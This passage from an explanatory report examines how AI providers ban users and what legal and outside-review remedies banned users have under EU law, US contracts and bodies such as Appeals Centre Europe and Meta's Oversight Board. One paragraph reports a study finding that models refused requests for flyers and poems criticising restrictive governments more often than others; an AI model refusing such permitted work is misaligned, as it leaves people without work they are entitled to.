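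Wan and colleagues say OpenAI has become less open about enforcement. In 2024 the company pointed to a GPT-4 document that described warnings, temporary suspensions, bans and human review. For 2025, they quote the equivalent document for o3, which mentions only that the model can refuse to make an image that might violate OpenAI's policies. OpenAI's EU report for 2024 gives a much fuller account of its bans, so the decline may partly reflect which documents the company and the researchers used.

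The index's overall average also fell, from 58 in 2024 to about 41, but that is weak evidence that companies became more secretive, because Wan and colleagues replaced or altered 91 of the 100 questions and made several stricter.

Earlier editions asked whether companies justified their enforcement decisions and offered appeals. The 2025 edition replaced those questions with ones about enforcement statistics and regional differences. Anthropic could therefore get full marks even though its emails to some banned users mentioned only unspecified "signals".

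Partnership on AI's more recent *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) rated the leading companies' progress on reporting incidents and policy violations as "moderate" and other providers' progress as "limited". The 13 providers it covered did not include xAI (Smith, 2026, *Report on foundation model impacts released*). The review also found that providers report child abuse material, but that nobody outside the companies knows how common other kinds of misuse are. Without that base rate, even an accurate count of bans can't show whether a provider is banning too many people or too few.

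## Legal rights of users who are cut off

Whether a banned user has a legal right to reasons or an appeal depends largely on where they live. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) may give users both rights, and EU data protection and consumer law can help where the DSA doesn't apply. Americans rely mainly on their contract, which the provider wrote.

### What the DSA demands

The DSA regulates intermediary services, which carry or store information for their users. Four articles in the text published by the Council of the EU cover most elements of due process.

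Article 14 requires a company to explain in its terms what restrictions it imposes and how it enforces them, including any use of algorithms and human review. The company must also enforce the terms in a "diligent, objective and proportionate manner", with regard to users' fundamental rights. Anthropic's usage policy allows any penalty from a warning to a ban for any suspected violation. That wording is clear enough, but banning someone over one borderline chat could well be disproportionate.

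Article 17 requires the company to give the user a statement of reasons by the day a ban takes effect. The statement must include the facts the company relied on, which term it believes the user broke and why, how software was used in the decision, and how to contest it. It must be specific enough for the user to contest the ban effectively, and Anthropic's letters about unspecified "signals" would not be. OpenAI writes that it "may" send reasons, but it must do so where Article 17 applies.

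Companies can automate these statements, and Husovec (2024), in *Fair Moderation Process*, expects the bigger ones to do so. They don't have to send one if they have no contact details for the user, if an authority ordered the restriction, or if the user was posting "deceptive high-volume commercial content". The last exception is meant for spam, and Husovec notes that it wouldn't usually cover war propaganda, which isn't commercial. A provider that shut down a network of fake political accounts inside the EU might therefore have to send a statement to each one.

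A bigger gap is that Article 17 covers only bans imposed because information the user provided was illegal or broke the terms. Husovec reads the DSA's definition of content moderation as covering behaviour as well as content, but even then it's doubtful that living in an unsupported country counts as behaviour. If Anthropic banned a Russian citizen in Berlin because it thought they lived in an unsupported country, they might have no right to reasons under the DSA.

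Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain to the company, free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise the decision, which can't be made by automation alone, and the company must give its reasons. If the complaint shows that the user's conduct didn't warrant the ban, the company has to reverse it. The article doesn't require a second appeal, so OpenAI's refusals to consider further appeals wouldn't necessarily violate it. But when rejecting a complaint, the company would have to tell the user about options for challenging the decision elsewhere.

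Article 21 lets users take the dispute to a certified body that is independent of the company, for free or for a nominal fee. The body normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in very complex cases, and if the user wins, the company pays the body's fees. The company doesn't have to obey the decision. The Appeals Centre, one such body, complains that platforms often force it to rule by default. Users can still go to court at any stage.

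These duties don't all apply to the same services. The last column below covers a user like Marta, the imaginary nurse, if she lived in the EU and lost her account over a private chat.

| Article | What the user gets | Which services it binds | Does it cover Marta's ban? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14 | Clear terms, applied proportionately | All intermediary services | Yes, if the chatbot is an intermediary service |
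| 17 | A statement of reasons | Hosting services | Probably, if the service saves her chats |
| 20 | An internal complaint, not decided by software alone | Online platforms, except small companies | Doubtful |
| 21 | An outside dispute body | Online platforms, except small companies | Doubtful |

Article 12, which is less well known, requires all intermediary services to give users a contact point that doesn't rely solely on automated tools. This is useful to someone who can't get past an automated reply. OpenAI's contact point for EU users is the AI chat on its help site, but it also lists a phone number, which may matter to users whose ban also blocks the chat. Anthropic uses the chat tool on its support site.

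### Host, platform or search engine

A hosting service stores information that a user provides, at the user's request. Whether a chatbot does this is disputed. In 2023 Philipp Hacker and colleagues argued that large generative models fall outside the definition because the model, not the user, produces the text. They also relied on an EU court ruling that a company can lose its status as a host if it stops being neutral, for example by promoting users' content, and argued that a company whose model writes the content is even less neutral.

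Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, accept this for the model's answers but not for the user's prompts. Users write the prompts, and ChatGPT stores them so that people can continue old conversations. Lorente and Gardhouse argue that an implied request is enough, though few users would describe this as asking for storage. They point out that the DSA's preamble mentions a "direct request" when discussing publishing information, but not when discussing storage.

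The argument is convincing for saved chats, because people who lose their accounts complain bitterly about losing them. It is less convincing for a business that sends requests through an API and keeps the answers on its own computers, because the provider could say that such a customer never asked it to store anything.

An online platform is a host that also spreads users' information to the public, meaning a potentially unlimited number of people. Private chats don't qualify, and Lorente and Gardhouse say that chats shared by link don't either, because ChatGPT has no public directory where strangers could find them. Their best example of a platform is OpenAI's public store of custom GPTs, which any registered user can search, but OpenAI is retiring custom GPTs.

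OpenAI accepts that it has some of the duties of a platform. Its DSA report for 2025 covers ChatGPT, ChatGPT Search, custom GPTs, the developer forum and the video generator Sora 1. In it, OpenAI wrote that users may challenge "certain moderation decisions" under Article 20, but did not specify which ones.

It is less clear how this applies to users who have one account for everything. If OpenAI bans Marta over a private chat, she also loses access to the developer forum, where her posts are public. She could argue that Article 20 applies because it covers decisions to close a user's account. OpenAI could reply that the offending text was never on a platform. There is some support for dividing a service in this way. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the European Commission designated Snapchat as a very large platform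 for its social network, not for its private messaging.

Anthropic treats only "some aspects" of Claude.ai as covered by the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA). Its overview for 2025 doesn't list those aspects, but it includes a count of blocked links, which suggests that web search is one of them. A user in Paris who lost their Claude account over an ordinary chat couldn't tell from the overview whether Anthropic thinks it owes them a statement of reasons.

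They could demand one anyway. If Anthropic refused, they could complain to their country's DSA regulator, which would normally pass the case to the regulator in Ireland, where Anthropic has its EU subsidiary. The DSA also lets users claim compensation for losses caused by a breach.

### ChatGPT becomes a very large search engine

The DSA defines an online search engine as an intermediary service that lets people search, in principle, all websites. It doesn't specify whether search engines are also hosts. Husovec leaves the question open, but Lorente and Gardhouse argue that search engines are hosts. The DSA recognises only three types of intermediary: services that transmit information, services that store it temporarily to speed up transmission, and hosts. EU legislators rejected a separate category for search engines. Of the three, hosting fits best, since search engines keep people's queries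 to personalise results.

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine. It is the first generative AI service in the strictest tier of the Digital Services Act (DSA), according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and OpenAI had reported an average of 159.1 million for ChatGPT's search function over the six months to March 2026. The Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because it can answer with or without searching the web.

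OpenAI's additional duties begin in January 2027. In *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*, Hajdari gives the end of November as the deadline, but also reports that the company has four months, which would run to the end of December.

Two of OpenAI's duties directly benefit banned users. It must publish a short, plain summary of its terms that includes the available remedies, and it must publish the terms in the official languages of every EU country where it offers the service. At present, a user in Greece may have to work out their appeal rights in English.

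Users also benefit indirectly from OpenAI's duty to assess and reduce the systemic risks of its service, including risks to fundamental rights, and to undergo an independent audit every year. A detector that wrongly banned thousands of people could count as a risk to their freedom of expression, but the assessment wouldn't reopen anyone's case. Approved researchers will be able to request data from OpenAI to study these risks. They could ask for a random sample of bans and measure the error rate, which OpenAI doesn't publish.

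OpenAI could object that its designation is for search and that most bans have nothing to do with search. Vermeulen and Lemoine say it is not yet clear whether the Commission will ever designate the chat function separately. They suggest it might still fall within the risk assessment as a system related to search.

The designation doesn't give banned users the right to an internal complaint or an outside dispute body, because Articles 20 and 21 bind platforms, and a search engine's size doesn't make it a platform. The designation does strengthen the case for a statement of reasons. If ChatGPT is a search engine, it is an intermediary service, and if Lorente and Gardhouse are right that search engines are hosts, Article 17 applies to it, though possibly only to its search function.

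### Bans by software alone

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects people in the EU whose personal data a company handles, whether or not the company is a hosting service. It can also cover a ban over location, age or payment, which Article 17 of the Digital Services Act may not cover. But it protects only people, so a company that lost its account couldn't use it.

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It exempts decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the person has explicitly consented to, or that the law authorises. Under the first two exceptions, the company must still let the person give their view, contest the decision and have a human intervene. So a provider can probably let software ban people, as long as a human is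 available afterwards.

A company may claim that its staff, rather than software, made the decision, as Uber did about drivers whose accounts it had deactivated for alleged fraud. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held that Uber hadn't shown that its employees' role was more than symbolic. It treated the deactivations as automated decisions and ruled that the drivers were entitled to an explanation of how Uber had made them.

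The EU's Court of Justice took a similar approach in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, which argued that it only calculated scores and that banks decided whether to lend. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank relied heavily on it. A provider therefore can't safely avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the classifier flags. The human review of violations and appeals described in OpenAI's *DSA Transparency Report* for 2024 would probably satisfy Article 22 if the reviewers really examined the cases. Anthropic hasn't made the same commitment on appeals, and software alone probably decides most of its bans.

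The user must also show that the ban affected them significantly. Losing an income, as the drivers did, plainly counts, while losing a free account opened that morning surely doesn't. Danny Mekić's case against the social network X falls in between. X made his account harder to find after he shared an article criticising proposed EU rules on child abuse material. In July 2024 the Amsterdam District Court ruled that this was an automated decision with a significant effect, because he used the account for his work. A translator who needs Claude every day could make the same argument, though a provider would answer that they can switch to another chatbot. That answer would be weaker if the user had years of work stored in Claude than if they used it only for drafting.

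Companies often say they can't explain a decision without revealing how their systems work. The Court of Justice addressed this in a February 2025 case about an Austrian woman who was refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. It held that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles the company actually applied to their data. If the company claims that this would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much to disclose. An AI provider could use this process to protect its detection methods while still giving the user an explanation.

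The GDPR can also help someone prepare an appeal. Users can request a copy of their personal data, including their conversations, and the company normally has to answer within a month, though it can withhold some information to protect other people's rights. A user who gets the conversations can read through them but still has to guess which one caused the ban. A data request may get a faster reply than an appeal, which has no firm deadline.

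Article 22 of the GDPR may become weaker. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting it to give companies more freedom to automate decisions connected with a contract.

### Unfair terms and business customers

Consumers in the EU can also challenge the terms of the contract. Under a 1993 directive, a standard term doesn't bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance against them. The directive's list of terms that may be unfair includes those that let a company end an open-ended contract without either reasonable notice or serious grounds, and those that force consumers to take disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. The UK has similar rules in its Consumer Rights Act 2015.

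Anthropic's consumer terms let the company end a user's access without notice if it believes the user has broken them. If the user was writing malware, Anthropic would have serious grounds. If the violation was minor, or Anthropic had no good reason for its belief, a court might refuse to apply the clause. The subscriber would then have a much stronger claim to a refund, because they could argue that Anthropic broke the contract.

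Germany's Federal Court of Justice has gone furthest in using this kind of law to require due process. In July 2021 it struck down Facebook's terms on deleting posts and suspending accounts. The court held that, except in narrowly defined cases, Facebook had to tell users about a planned suspension, give them the reason, let them reply and then decide again. The ruling predates the DSA and requires more than the DSA's Article 17, which allows a company to send its reasons on the day of the ban.

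An AI provider could argue that the Facebook case doesn't apply to it. The court gave weight to users' freedom of expression on a large social network, whereas a private chat has no audience. Warning someone designing a weapon that their account is about to close also wouldn't make sense, although the court's exceptions could cover such cases.

Mekić also won on contract grounds. In a separate judgment that July, the Amsterdam court found that X's reasons for restricting his account did not meet the DSA's requirements. It also held that the term allowing X to limit a paying customer's access at will was unfair. These are lower-court decisions, but they suggest that a European subscriber should rely on several laws at once, because a judge who doubted that ChatGPT was a host under the DSA could still find a contract term unfair.

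Businesses can't rely on consumer law, but since 2020 a separate EU regulation has protected those that sell to consumers through an online intermediary, such as a marketplace or app store. The intermediary must give its reasons before or when it restricts a business's sales, and must normally give 30 days' notice before ending its service to that business. A developer that sold an app through an AI provider's store might qualify, but a bank that bought API access for its own staff would not.

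The DSA left that regulation in force. In November 2025 the Commission proposed repealing most of it, saying it overlaps with newer laws, so a business should check whether it still applies before relying on it. Most API customers were never covered, so a repeal would make little difference to them.

### What is left in an American contract

The US Constitution doesn't bind private providers. The Supreme Court applied this principle in *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019), which involved a private operator of public-access television channels. Users who challenge a cutoff therefore have to show that the provider broke a promise or violated a law.

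Users who sue over a ban can struggle to show that the provider broke a promise. Twitter permanently banned Meghan Murphy, a Canadian journalist, who sued for breach of contract, arguing that the company had changed its rules and applied them to her older posts. In 2021 a California appeals court rejected the claim, finding that Twitter had broken no promise because its terms let it close accounts "for any or no reason". The court also held that the company was protected by Section 230, a federal law that shields online services from many claims over content their users provide. AI providers would probably raise the same defence, since banned users provided the prompts, but it is less clear that a private chat resembles the publishing that Section 230 was meant to protect.

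Anthropic's terms are narrower, because Anthropic must believe that a user broke them before cutting that user off. Under American contract law, a company must generally use this kind of discretion in good faith. A user could win by showing that Anthropic never believed the accusation and wanted to get rid of them for another reason. Winning would be much harder if Anthropic's belief was honest but mistaken.

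Consumer protection law can help users whose provider misled them. If a company advertised that a person reviewed every appeal but let software reject most of them, state laws against deceptive business practices might let a customer sue. Those laws wouldn't help someone whose provider had never promised human review, so a company can reduce this legal risk by promising less.

Other terms in the contract can block even a good claim. In *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, Newman and Sawicki (2026) examined the terms of 86 generative AI tools that their research assistants collected between January and May 2025. At least two assistants coded each contract. Newman and Sawicki recorded many of the clauses that would determine a banned user's options, though they didn't count termination clauses.

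| Clause | Share of the 86 tools | What it means for a banned user |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Excludes some types of damages | 96.5% | Often no compensation for lost work or income |
| Lets one side change the terms alone | 96.5% | The rules may change after sign-up |
| Rules out negligence claims | 84.9% | A careless ban may have no remedy |
| Fixes or caps damages | 83.7% | A win is worth little |
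| Chooses where to settle disputes | 81.4% | Often Northern California |
| Requires arbitration | 54.7% | No ordinary lawsuit for most claims |
| Bans class actions | 51.2% | Users can't combine small claims |

Arbitration clauses were less common in the AI contracts than in other online contracts. An earlier survey of other industries, which Newman and Sawicki cite, found them in 66%. Most of the AI contracts with an arbitration clause also leave some claims to the courts, and 31 of the 47 allow cases in small-claims court, which suits users who want a refund without paying a lawyer.

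OpenAI's users can opt out of arbitration within 30 days of creating an account or of a change to the terms. Someone banned a year after signing up has probably missed the deadline, unless OpenAI has just updated its terms. Users must try to settle a dispute informally before arbitration. According to OpenAI's *Informal Dispute Resolutions*, either side can start arbitration if the dispute isn't settled within 60 days. The dispute form directs users to their account settings for one detail, but they can't open those settings if they can't log in.

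The damages clauses discourage claims more than the arbitration clauses do. Of the 72 contracts that fix or cap damages, 24 base the amount only on what the customer paid, which is nothing for a free account. Another 41 use both the customer's payments and a fixed sum, often whichever is greater. The other seven use only a fixed sum, between $50 and $500.

Suppose a designer on a $20-a-month ChatGPT plan loses a $3,000 commission because OpenAI banned them by mistake. OpenAI excludes liability for lost profits, so the designer may recover nothing. Even if a judge or arbitrator allowed the claim, the liability cap would limit it to $240. The designer might get more if a court refused to enforce these clauses, but arguing that could easily cost more than $3,000.

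Class actions exist for small losses shared by many people. If a fault wrongly suspended 10,000 subscribers and each lost $20, no one would hire a lawyer alone, but together they would have a $200,000 claim. Newman and Sawicki found class-action bans in 44 of the contracts, and 41 of those also require arbitration. American courts almost always enforce that combination. OpenAI restored accounts in bulk after its June fault, but customers with such terms could put little legal pressure on a company that did nothing.

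Two-thirds of the contracts also have a merger clause, which cancels promises made outside the written agreement. If a user relies on a help page that describes a ban as the penalty for repeated violations, the provider could argue that under this clause only the terms count.

Newman and Sawicki want legislators to void the most one-sided terms and to consider penalties for companies that use several of them together. They argue that voiding alone isn't enough, because a clause that no court would enforce can still deter people from suing. That seems right for account bans, since someone who has just lost a $20 subscription is likely to read "no liability" and give up.

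### No famous case yet

The best-known rulings on lost or restricted accounts involve Uber, Facebook, X and Twitter, not AI models. If a user has won a case over a chatbot ban, the ruling is not commonly cited as precedent.

Few such cases are likely in the United States, because the sums are small and arbitration usually happens in private. Thirteen of the contracts in Newman and Sawicki's sample explicitly require the parties to keep disputes confidential. A provider could also end most lawsuits by restoring the account and refunding the subscription, which would suit the customer but leave the legal question undecided.

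A test case is more likely to succeed in Europe. The best claimant would be a self-employed subscriber who had used one chatbot for years, was banned without a specific reason and never got an answer from a person. They could claim under Article 22 of the GDPR and the law on unfair terms without proving that a chatbot is a host. They could also add a claim under Article 17 of the DSA, which would depend on the judge agreeing that it is one.

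## Review by bodies outside the company

A lawsuit over a chatbot ban can depend on whether the chatbot is legally a host or whether a contract term is fair. Most banned users have a simpler dispute over whether they did what the provider accused them of. A dispute body or review board outside the company could settle that more cheaply than a court, and probably faster.

An outside reviewer needs independence, access to the evidence, a standard to apply and the power to secure a remedy. Suppose Marta, the imaginary nurse, appeals her ban to an outside body. If the provider can cut the reviewers' budget or replace them after an unwelcome ruling, she has little reason to trust them. If the provider withholds the conversation, the reviewers can only guess whom to believe. If the rule they apply lets the provider act on mere suspicion, she could lose even though they believe her. If the provider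 can ignore their ruling, she could win and still not get her account back.

The fullest evidence on how outside review works comes from social media, mainly from Appeals Centre Europe and the Oversight Board that Meta set up for Facebook and Instagram. Neither body hears complaints about chatbot bans.

### Winning without anyone seeing the evidence

Appeals Centre Europe is one of the dispute bodies users can turn to under Article 21 of the Digital Services Act. It covers Facebook, Instagram, Threads, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and users can submit disputes for free. Its staff ask the platform for the content and judge whether the platform followed its own policies, taking human rights into account. The Appeals Centre decided over 10,200 disputes in the twelve months to the end of March 2026, in an average of 65 days each.

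Staff overturned the platform's decision in 59% of the nearly 3,000 cases where they saw the content. Most of those cases were complaints about harmful posts that a platform had left up, so the figure is a poor guide to how often staff overturn bans.

| What the user disputed | Eligible disputes | Decided on the evidence | Platform overturned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A suspended account | More than 5,000 | Fewer than 150 | 35% |
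| A removed post | About 2,000 | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| A post left up | Nearly 5,000 | More than 2,100 | 63% |

The Centre therefore examined the evidence in less than 3% of the eligible disputes over suspensions. Platforms were right in about two-thirds of these, but they had in effect chosen which cases the Centre could examine. If they sent evidence mostly when the violation was obvious, they would have lost a larger share of the other cases.

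Some of these cases were easy to decide once staff had the evidence. A user in the Netherlands lost because the post that led TikTok to suspend their account praised throwing a brick into someone's apartment. A user in Romania won because the post TikTok had called hate speech didn't degrade anyone from a protected group. TikTok told the Centre it had carried out that decision.

When a platform doesn't send the content within 30 days, the Centre can rule for the user by default. It did this in 7,378 cases, or 72% of all its decisions. Some platforms said they couldn't find the content, even though the user had supplied the details the platforms had agreed to search by. Others sent material of little use, such as the user's profile bio. Some argued that Article 21 doesn't cover people suspended for repeatedly posting possible violations, which the Centre says is wrong.

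A user who wins by default, because the platform never responded, may still not get their account back. A default judgment from an ordinary civil court can be enforced, but under Article 21 the platform has to engage with the process in good faith and doesn't have to obey the ruling. It also has little reason to obey a default ruling voluntarily, since nobody has found that the ban was wrong.

The Centre doesn't receive consistent data on what platforms do after its rulings, but platforms seem to follow few of them, even when staff have read the content. The Centre sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on posts that three civil society groups wanted removed, and it knew of only a handful that the platforms had carried out.

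Default rulings also inflate the share of disputes that users appear to win. Users won 88% of the Centre's decisions if defaults count as wins. Maynard found that large platforms lost 85.5% of the 7,770 disputes that outside bodies decided in the second half of 2025. That figure doesn't separate default rulings from the rest, so it is weak evidence that the platforms were wrong that often.

The Centre doesn't take disputes about hacked accounts, impersonation, copyright or child sexual abuse material, which excludes some of the users who most need a review. A body for AI users with the same limits would have turned away seeyoshirun, the writer who said OpenAI had banned them after treating their fiction about adults as child abuse material. This is among the worst false accusations a user can face, but it is hard for an outsider to review because the law tightly restricts who may possess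 such material. For text, a provider could at least let a few specially authorised reviewers read the passage on its own premises.

### The Oversight Board's first banned account

Meta launched the Oversight Board in 2019, and it began taking cases in 2020. It now has 20 members from around the world. Meta must follow the Board's rulings on individual posts but only has to respond to its policy recommendations. In *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (2026), Board members Kenji Yoshino and Ronaldo Lemos count more than 200 decisions and more than 300 recommendations. By the Board's own count, Meta has adopted about 75% of the recommendations in whole or in part.

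Meta funds the Board through an irrevocable trust, so it can't take money back after a ruling it dislikes, but it can decline to pay more. In April 2026 Meta told members that it might stop funding the Board after 2028, according to Tech Brew's *Meta may cut the cord on its “supreme court”* (2026), which cites the newsletter Platformer. In May it committed additional money to keep the Board running through 2028. The Board didn't disclose the amount, according to Reuters' *Meta commits extra funding to oversight board until 2028* (2026), but in 2024 Meta had promised at least $30 million a year for three years. Quartz (2026) reported that some of the money for 2028 had not yet reached the Board.

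Users can appeal to Meta's Oversight Board about posts but not about bans. The Board took its first ban case in January 2026, as a pilot, because Meta referred it. In 2025, Meta had permanently disabled an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers. Two of the account's posts showed a bullseye over a journalist's face. Meta acted on these threats only after the journalist complained through Meta employees she knew.

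In *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (4 June 2026), the Oversight Board upheld a ban by Meta because the user's threats were so severe, but criticised the company's procedure. Meta's rules on bans were spread over several pages that contradicted each other, for example on whether users might lose the ability to post for 30 days after five strikes or ten. Meta had no clear framework for deciding which threats were severe enough for an immediate ban. It had restricted this account ten times, but only by stopping the user from broadcasting live, and the next penalty was a permanent ban. The Board suggested putting such accounts into read-only mode for a set period, a penalty that a chatbot provider could also use.

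The Board made its first ruling on due process for banned users after hearing from the journalist but not from the banned user. That probably made no difference here, since the posts were clear and the Board found no sign that the threats were figurative. But a company that picks the cases can pick bans it is confident about, so mistaken bans may never reach the Board.

Because the case was a pilot, the Board made no formal recommendations. It set out principles for social media companies instead, and AI providers could adopt most of them with few changes:

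- **Rules.** Companies should publish the threshold for each penalty and say which violations lead to an immediate ban.
- **Reasons.** They should tell users which rule they broke, what part software played and whether a government had asked for the review or the ban. Banned users should still be able to see this.
- **Appeals.** They should let users explain themselves in writing, and shouldn't put an appeal through "the same automated process" that produced the ban.
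- **Figures.** They should publish how many accounts they ban under each rule, with breakdowns by region and language.

Anthropic's published totals include none of those breakdowns. Meta welcomed the Oversight Board's ruling and said it would review the Board's suggestions, according to MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process*.

More than 750 people and groups sent usable comments on the case. Many said Meta had banned them for child exploitation material they had never posted, or had rejected their appeals within moments. The Board didn't verify these stories, and under its charter it can't take such complaints as appeals.

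The Oversight Board took 135 days from selecting the case to publishing its ruling, which is far too slow for someone who needs an account this week. In October 2026, shortly before the US midterm elections, Meta mistakenly removed the Instagram account of No Kings, a protest movement. In a statement, the co-chairs of the Oversight Board (2026) asked why Meta hadn't fixed the mistake much sooner and why No Kings wasn't in cross-check, a Meta programme that guarantees human review before the company penalises certain important accounts.

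### The Board turns to AI companies

In early 2026, Anthropic published a constitution for Claude, an 80-page statement of the values and behaviour it wants from the model. Suzanne Nossel, a member of the Oversight Board, responded with the essay *Claude’s Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight*, which gives her own view and not necessarily the Board's. She objected that Anthropic had written its safety promises as directions to the model rather than as assurances to users. She argued that the framers of the US Constitution added a bill of rights because they knew that even a well-meaning government would overreach and make mistakes.

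Nossel wanted users to have clear rules, notice and an explanation when a decision materially affects them, and ways to contest harmful answers and unexplained refusals. She also wanted an independent body that would publish its reasoning.

Her complaint that there are no appeals applies better to the constitution than to the company. Anthropic bans people under its usage policy and terms, and it has an appeal form. But the form gives users no right to specific reasons or to a reviewer from outside the company, so her case for both still holds. Her proposal is also much broader than a review of bans. Claude can refuse one person many times in a day, so a body that heard disputes over refusals would need some way to choose among them.

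In July, Yoshino and Lemos set out what such a body would need, including binding decisions, irrevocable funding, published reasons and members whom the company can't remove without cause. They also wanted it to apply standards that the company can't change for convenience. The Oversight Board uses international human rights law for this. That law would help a reviewer decide whether a permanent ban was a proportionate response to one borderline chat, but it would help much less in deciding whether Marta's question about medicines was innocent.

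They compared this with Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose appointees hold a majority on the company's board of directors. They noted that the trust's governing agreement is secret, its trustees serve one-year terms, and shareholders can override its decisions in ways outsiders barely understand. The trust is meant to hold Anthropic to its mission, and banned users can't appeal to it.

The Board members have relevant experience but also an interest in the outcome, since the Board wants to work for more companies. At the end of 2025 its co-chair Paolo Carozza described "really preliminary" conversations with other technology firms, according to Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board wants to expand its powers in 2026* (2025). Engadget's *Meta isn’t setting its Oversight Board free just yet* reports that some AI companies later signalled privately that they were open to working with the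 Board, but Meta declined to move the process forward. If that is right, Meta has been able to keep the Board from finding a second source of income, even though it can't dictate the Board's rulings.

The Board then tried to influence AI companies without their agreement. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (July 2026) tested ten models by asking them for flyers and poems criticising governments. On average, the models refused 34% of requests about countries that restrict speech and 14% of requests about countries that don't. The Board called on AI companies to tell users when a law, a company policy or government pressure had affected an answer. It had no formal way to make them do so, and no company besides Meta had publicly shown interest in working with it, according to Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression*.

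On 1 October the Board wrote an open letter to AI companies. Its main demands, according to Sina Finance (2026), were that any oversight body should have a diverse membership, not work in isolation and be independent of the companies it oversees.

OpenAI had already said on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). It would reportedly be called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and be modelled on FINRA, the body through which American brokers regulate themselves (Stan, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, 2026). The plan is meant to make models safer, not to hear users' appeals, but the companies could also copy FINRA's arbitration service for customers in dispute with their brokers.

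### When the evidence is a private chat

Most disputes at the Appeals Centre are about posts that other people could see, but a chatbot dispute is usually about a private conversation, which might include the user's medical history or an employer's source code. Users can solve much of the privacy problem by agreeing, on the appeal form, to let the reviewer read the relevant chats, but they can't consent for other people. If Marta had pasted in a patient's notes, the provider would have to remove the patient's name before the reviewer saw the chat.

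A user who can export their data could also send the conversation directly. The provider would then need to confirm that the user hadn't edited it, and the user would need to know which conversation to send.

Platforms often failed to produce the last post that led to a suspension, and some AI bans have no equivalent. If a provider bans someone because of a pattern across 200 chats, the reviewer needs the summary that led to the ban and enough of the original chats to check it. The simplest solution is for the provider to save this material in a case file whenever it bans an account. Its own appeals staff need it too.

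Reviewers can decide whether Marta was planning a poisoning by reading what she wrote, without knowing how a classifier works. When the evidence is a payment card or a login location, a few vetted reviewers could see it in confidence while the user is told only the substance, such as that the provider believes they opened the account in Moscow.

British courts go further in some national security cases. A security-cleared lawyer, called a special advocate, challenges secret evidence on behalf of a person who isn't allowed to see it. Once the advocate has seen the evidence, they generally can't discuss it with that person. If account appeals worked this way, a user who had borrowed a cousin's payment card might never get the chance to say so. The procedure would also cost far too much for a dispute over a $20 subscription, though it might be worth the cost for a bank that had lost its API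 access.

Some cases also need specialists. An expert on free speech can judge whether a slogan is a threat, but it takes a biologist to tell whether a series of questions about a virus is ordinary coursework. A reviewer without the relevant expertise will probably defer to the provider.

The volume of cases may be manageable. By Maynard's count, large social media platforms received about one outside dispute for every 3,000 internal complaints they decided. At that rate, Anthropic's 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026 would lead to only about 130 outside disputes. The real number would surely be higher, because losing an account is worse than losing a post. If one in ten of the 356,000 unsuccessful appeals went to an outside body, it would receive 35,600 cases in six months, whereas the Appeals Centre examined the evidence in fewer than 3,000 cases in a year. If each case took an hour,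 the body would need about 38 full-time reviewers, which a company of Anthropic's size could easily afford.

Scripted appeals could push the number much higher. In the second half of 2025, large platforms imposed 1.65 million suspensions for "manifestly unfounded complaints", more than 90% of them at YouTube. An AI dispute body could charge a small deposit and refund it to everyone whose appeal was genuine, whether or not they won. The deposit would barely affect someone appealing for one account but would be expensive for a fraudster appealing for 10,000.

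### An appeal body, a board or an auditor

Outside review of AI bans could take at least three forms.

| | Binding appeal body | Board for selected cases | Auditor of samples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Which bans it reviews | Any that a user brings after losing the internal appeal | A few that raise wider questions | A random selection, including bans nobody appealed |
| What a wrongly banned user gets | The account, data or money back | The same, but only if the board picks their case | Nothing, unless the provider has to correct the mistakes |
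| What it does best | Corrects mistakes about individuals | Exposes unclear or unfair rules | Finds faulty detectors |
| Main weakness | Misses users who never appeal | Reaches very few people | Gives nobody a hearing |

An appeal body whose rulings bind the provider would help banned users most. It wouldn't need a new law, because a provider could promise in its terms of service to follow the body's rulings, much as Meta has agreed to obey the Oversight Board on individual posts. If the provider then ignored a ruling, the user would at least have a claim for breach of contract.

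The body would also need a better way than the Appeals Centre has to handle providers that don't respond. The provider's promise could include restoring the account if it doesn't send the evidence by a deadline, which would give it a reason to respond. For the most dangerous accusations, such as helping to make a weapon, the body could extend the deadline and keep the account closed in the meantime.

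Its remedies could vary in the same way. If reviewers were fairly sure that a chemistry student was harmless, but not sure enough to restore access to the model, they could still order the provider to refund the subscription and hand over the student's coursework. The Appeals Centre's average of 65 days would be a long wait for someone who works with a chatbot every day, so the body should be able to order an export of harmless files as soon as it accepts the case.

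A board that hears selected cases can question the rule itself, which an ordinary appeal can't. If Anthropic really had banned people for holding a Russian passport, one published ruling could settle the matter for everyone in that position. But the board would have to choose its own cases from users' complaints, which the Oversight Board can't yet do for bans. An appeal body could achieve much of the same if it published its reasons and had the power to rule a policy unfair.

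An auditor is the cheapest of the three, because it needs to check only a random sample of bans. It would also find mistakes that no appeal had uncovered. If the auditor found that one detector was wrong about a third of the students it flagged, the provider could reopen every ban based on that detector, including those of students who had given up and moved to another chatbot. The auditor's contract should require the provider to reopen these bans, because otherwise the provider could publish the error rate and leave the students banned.

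## Cutting off rivals and business customers

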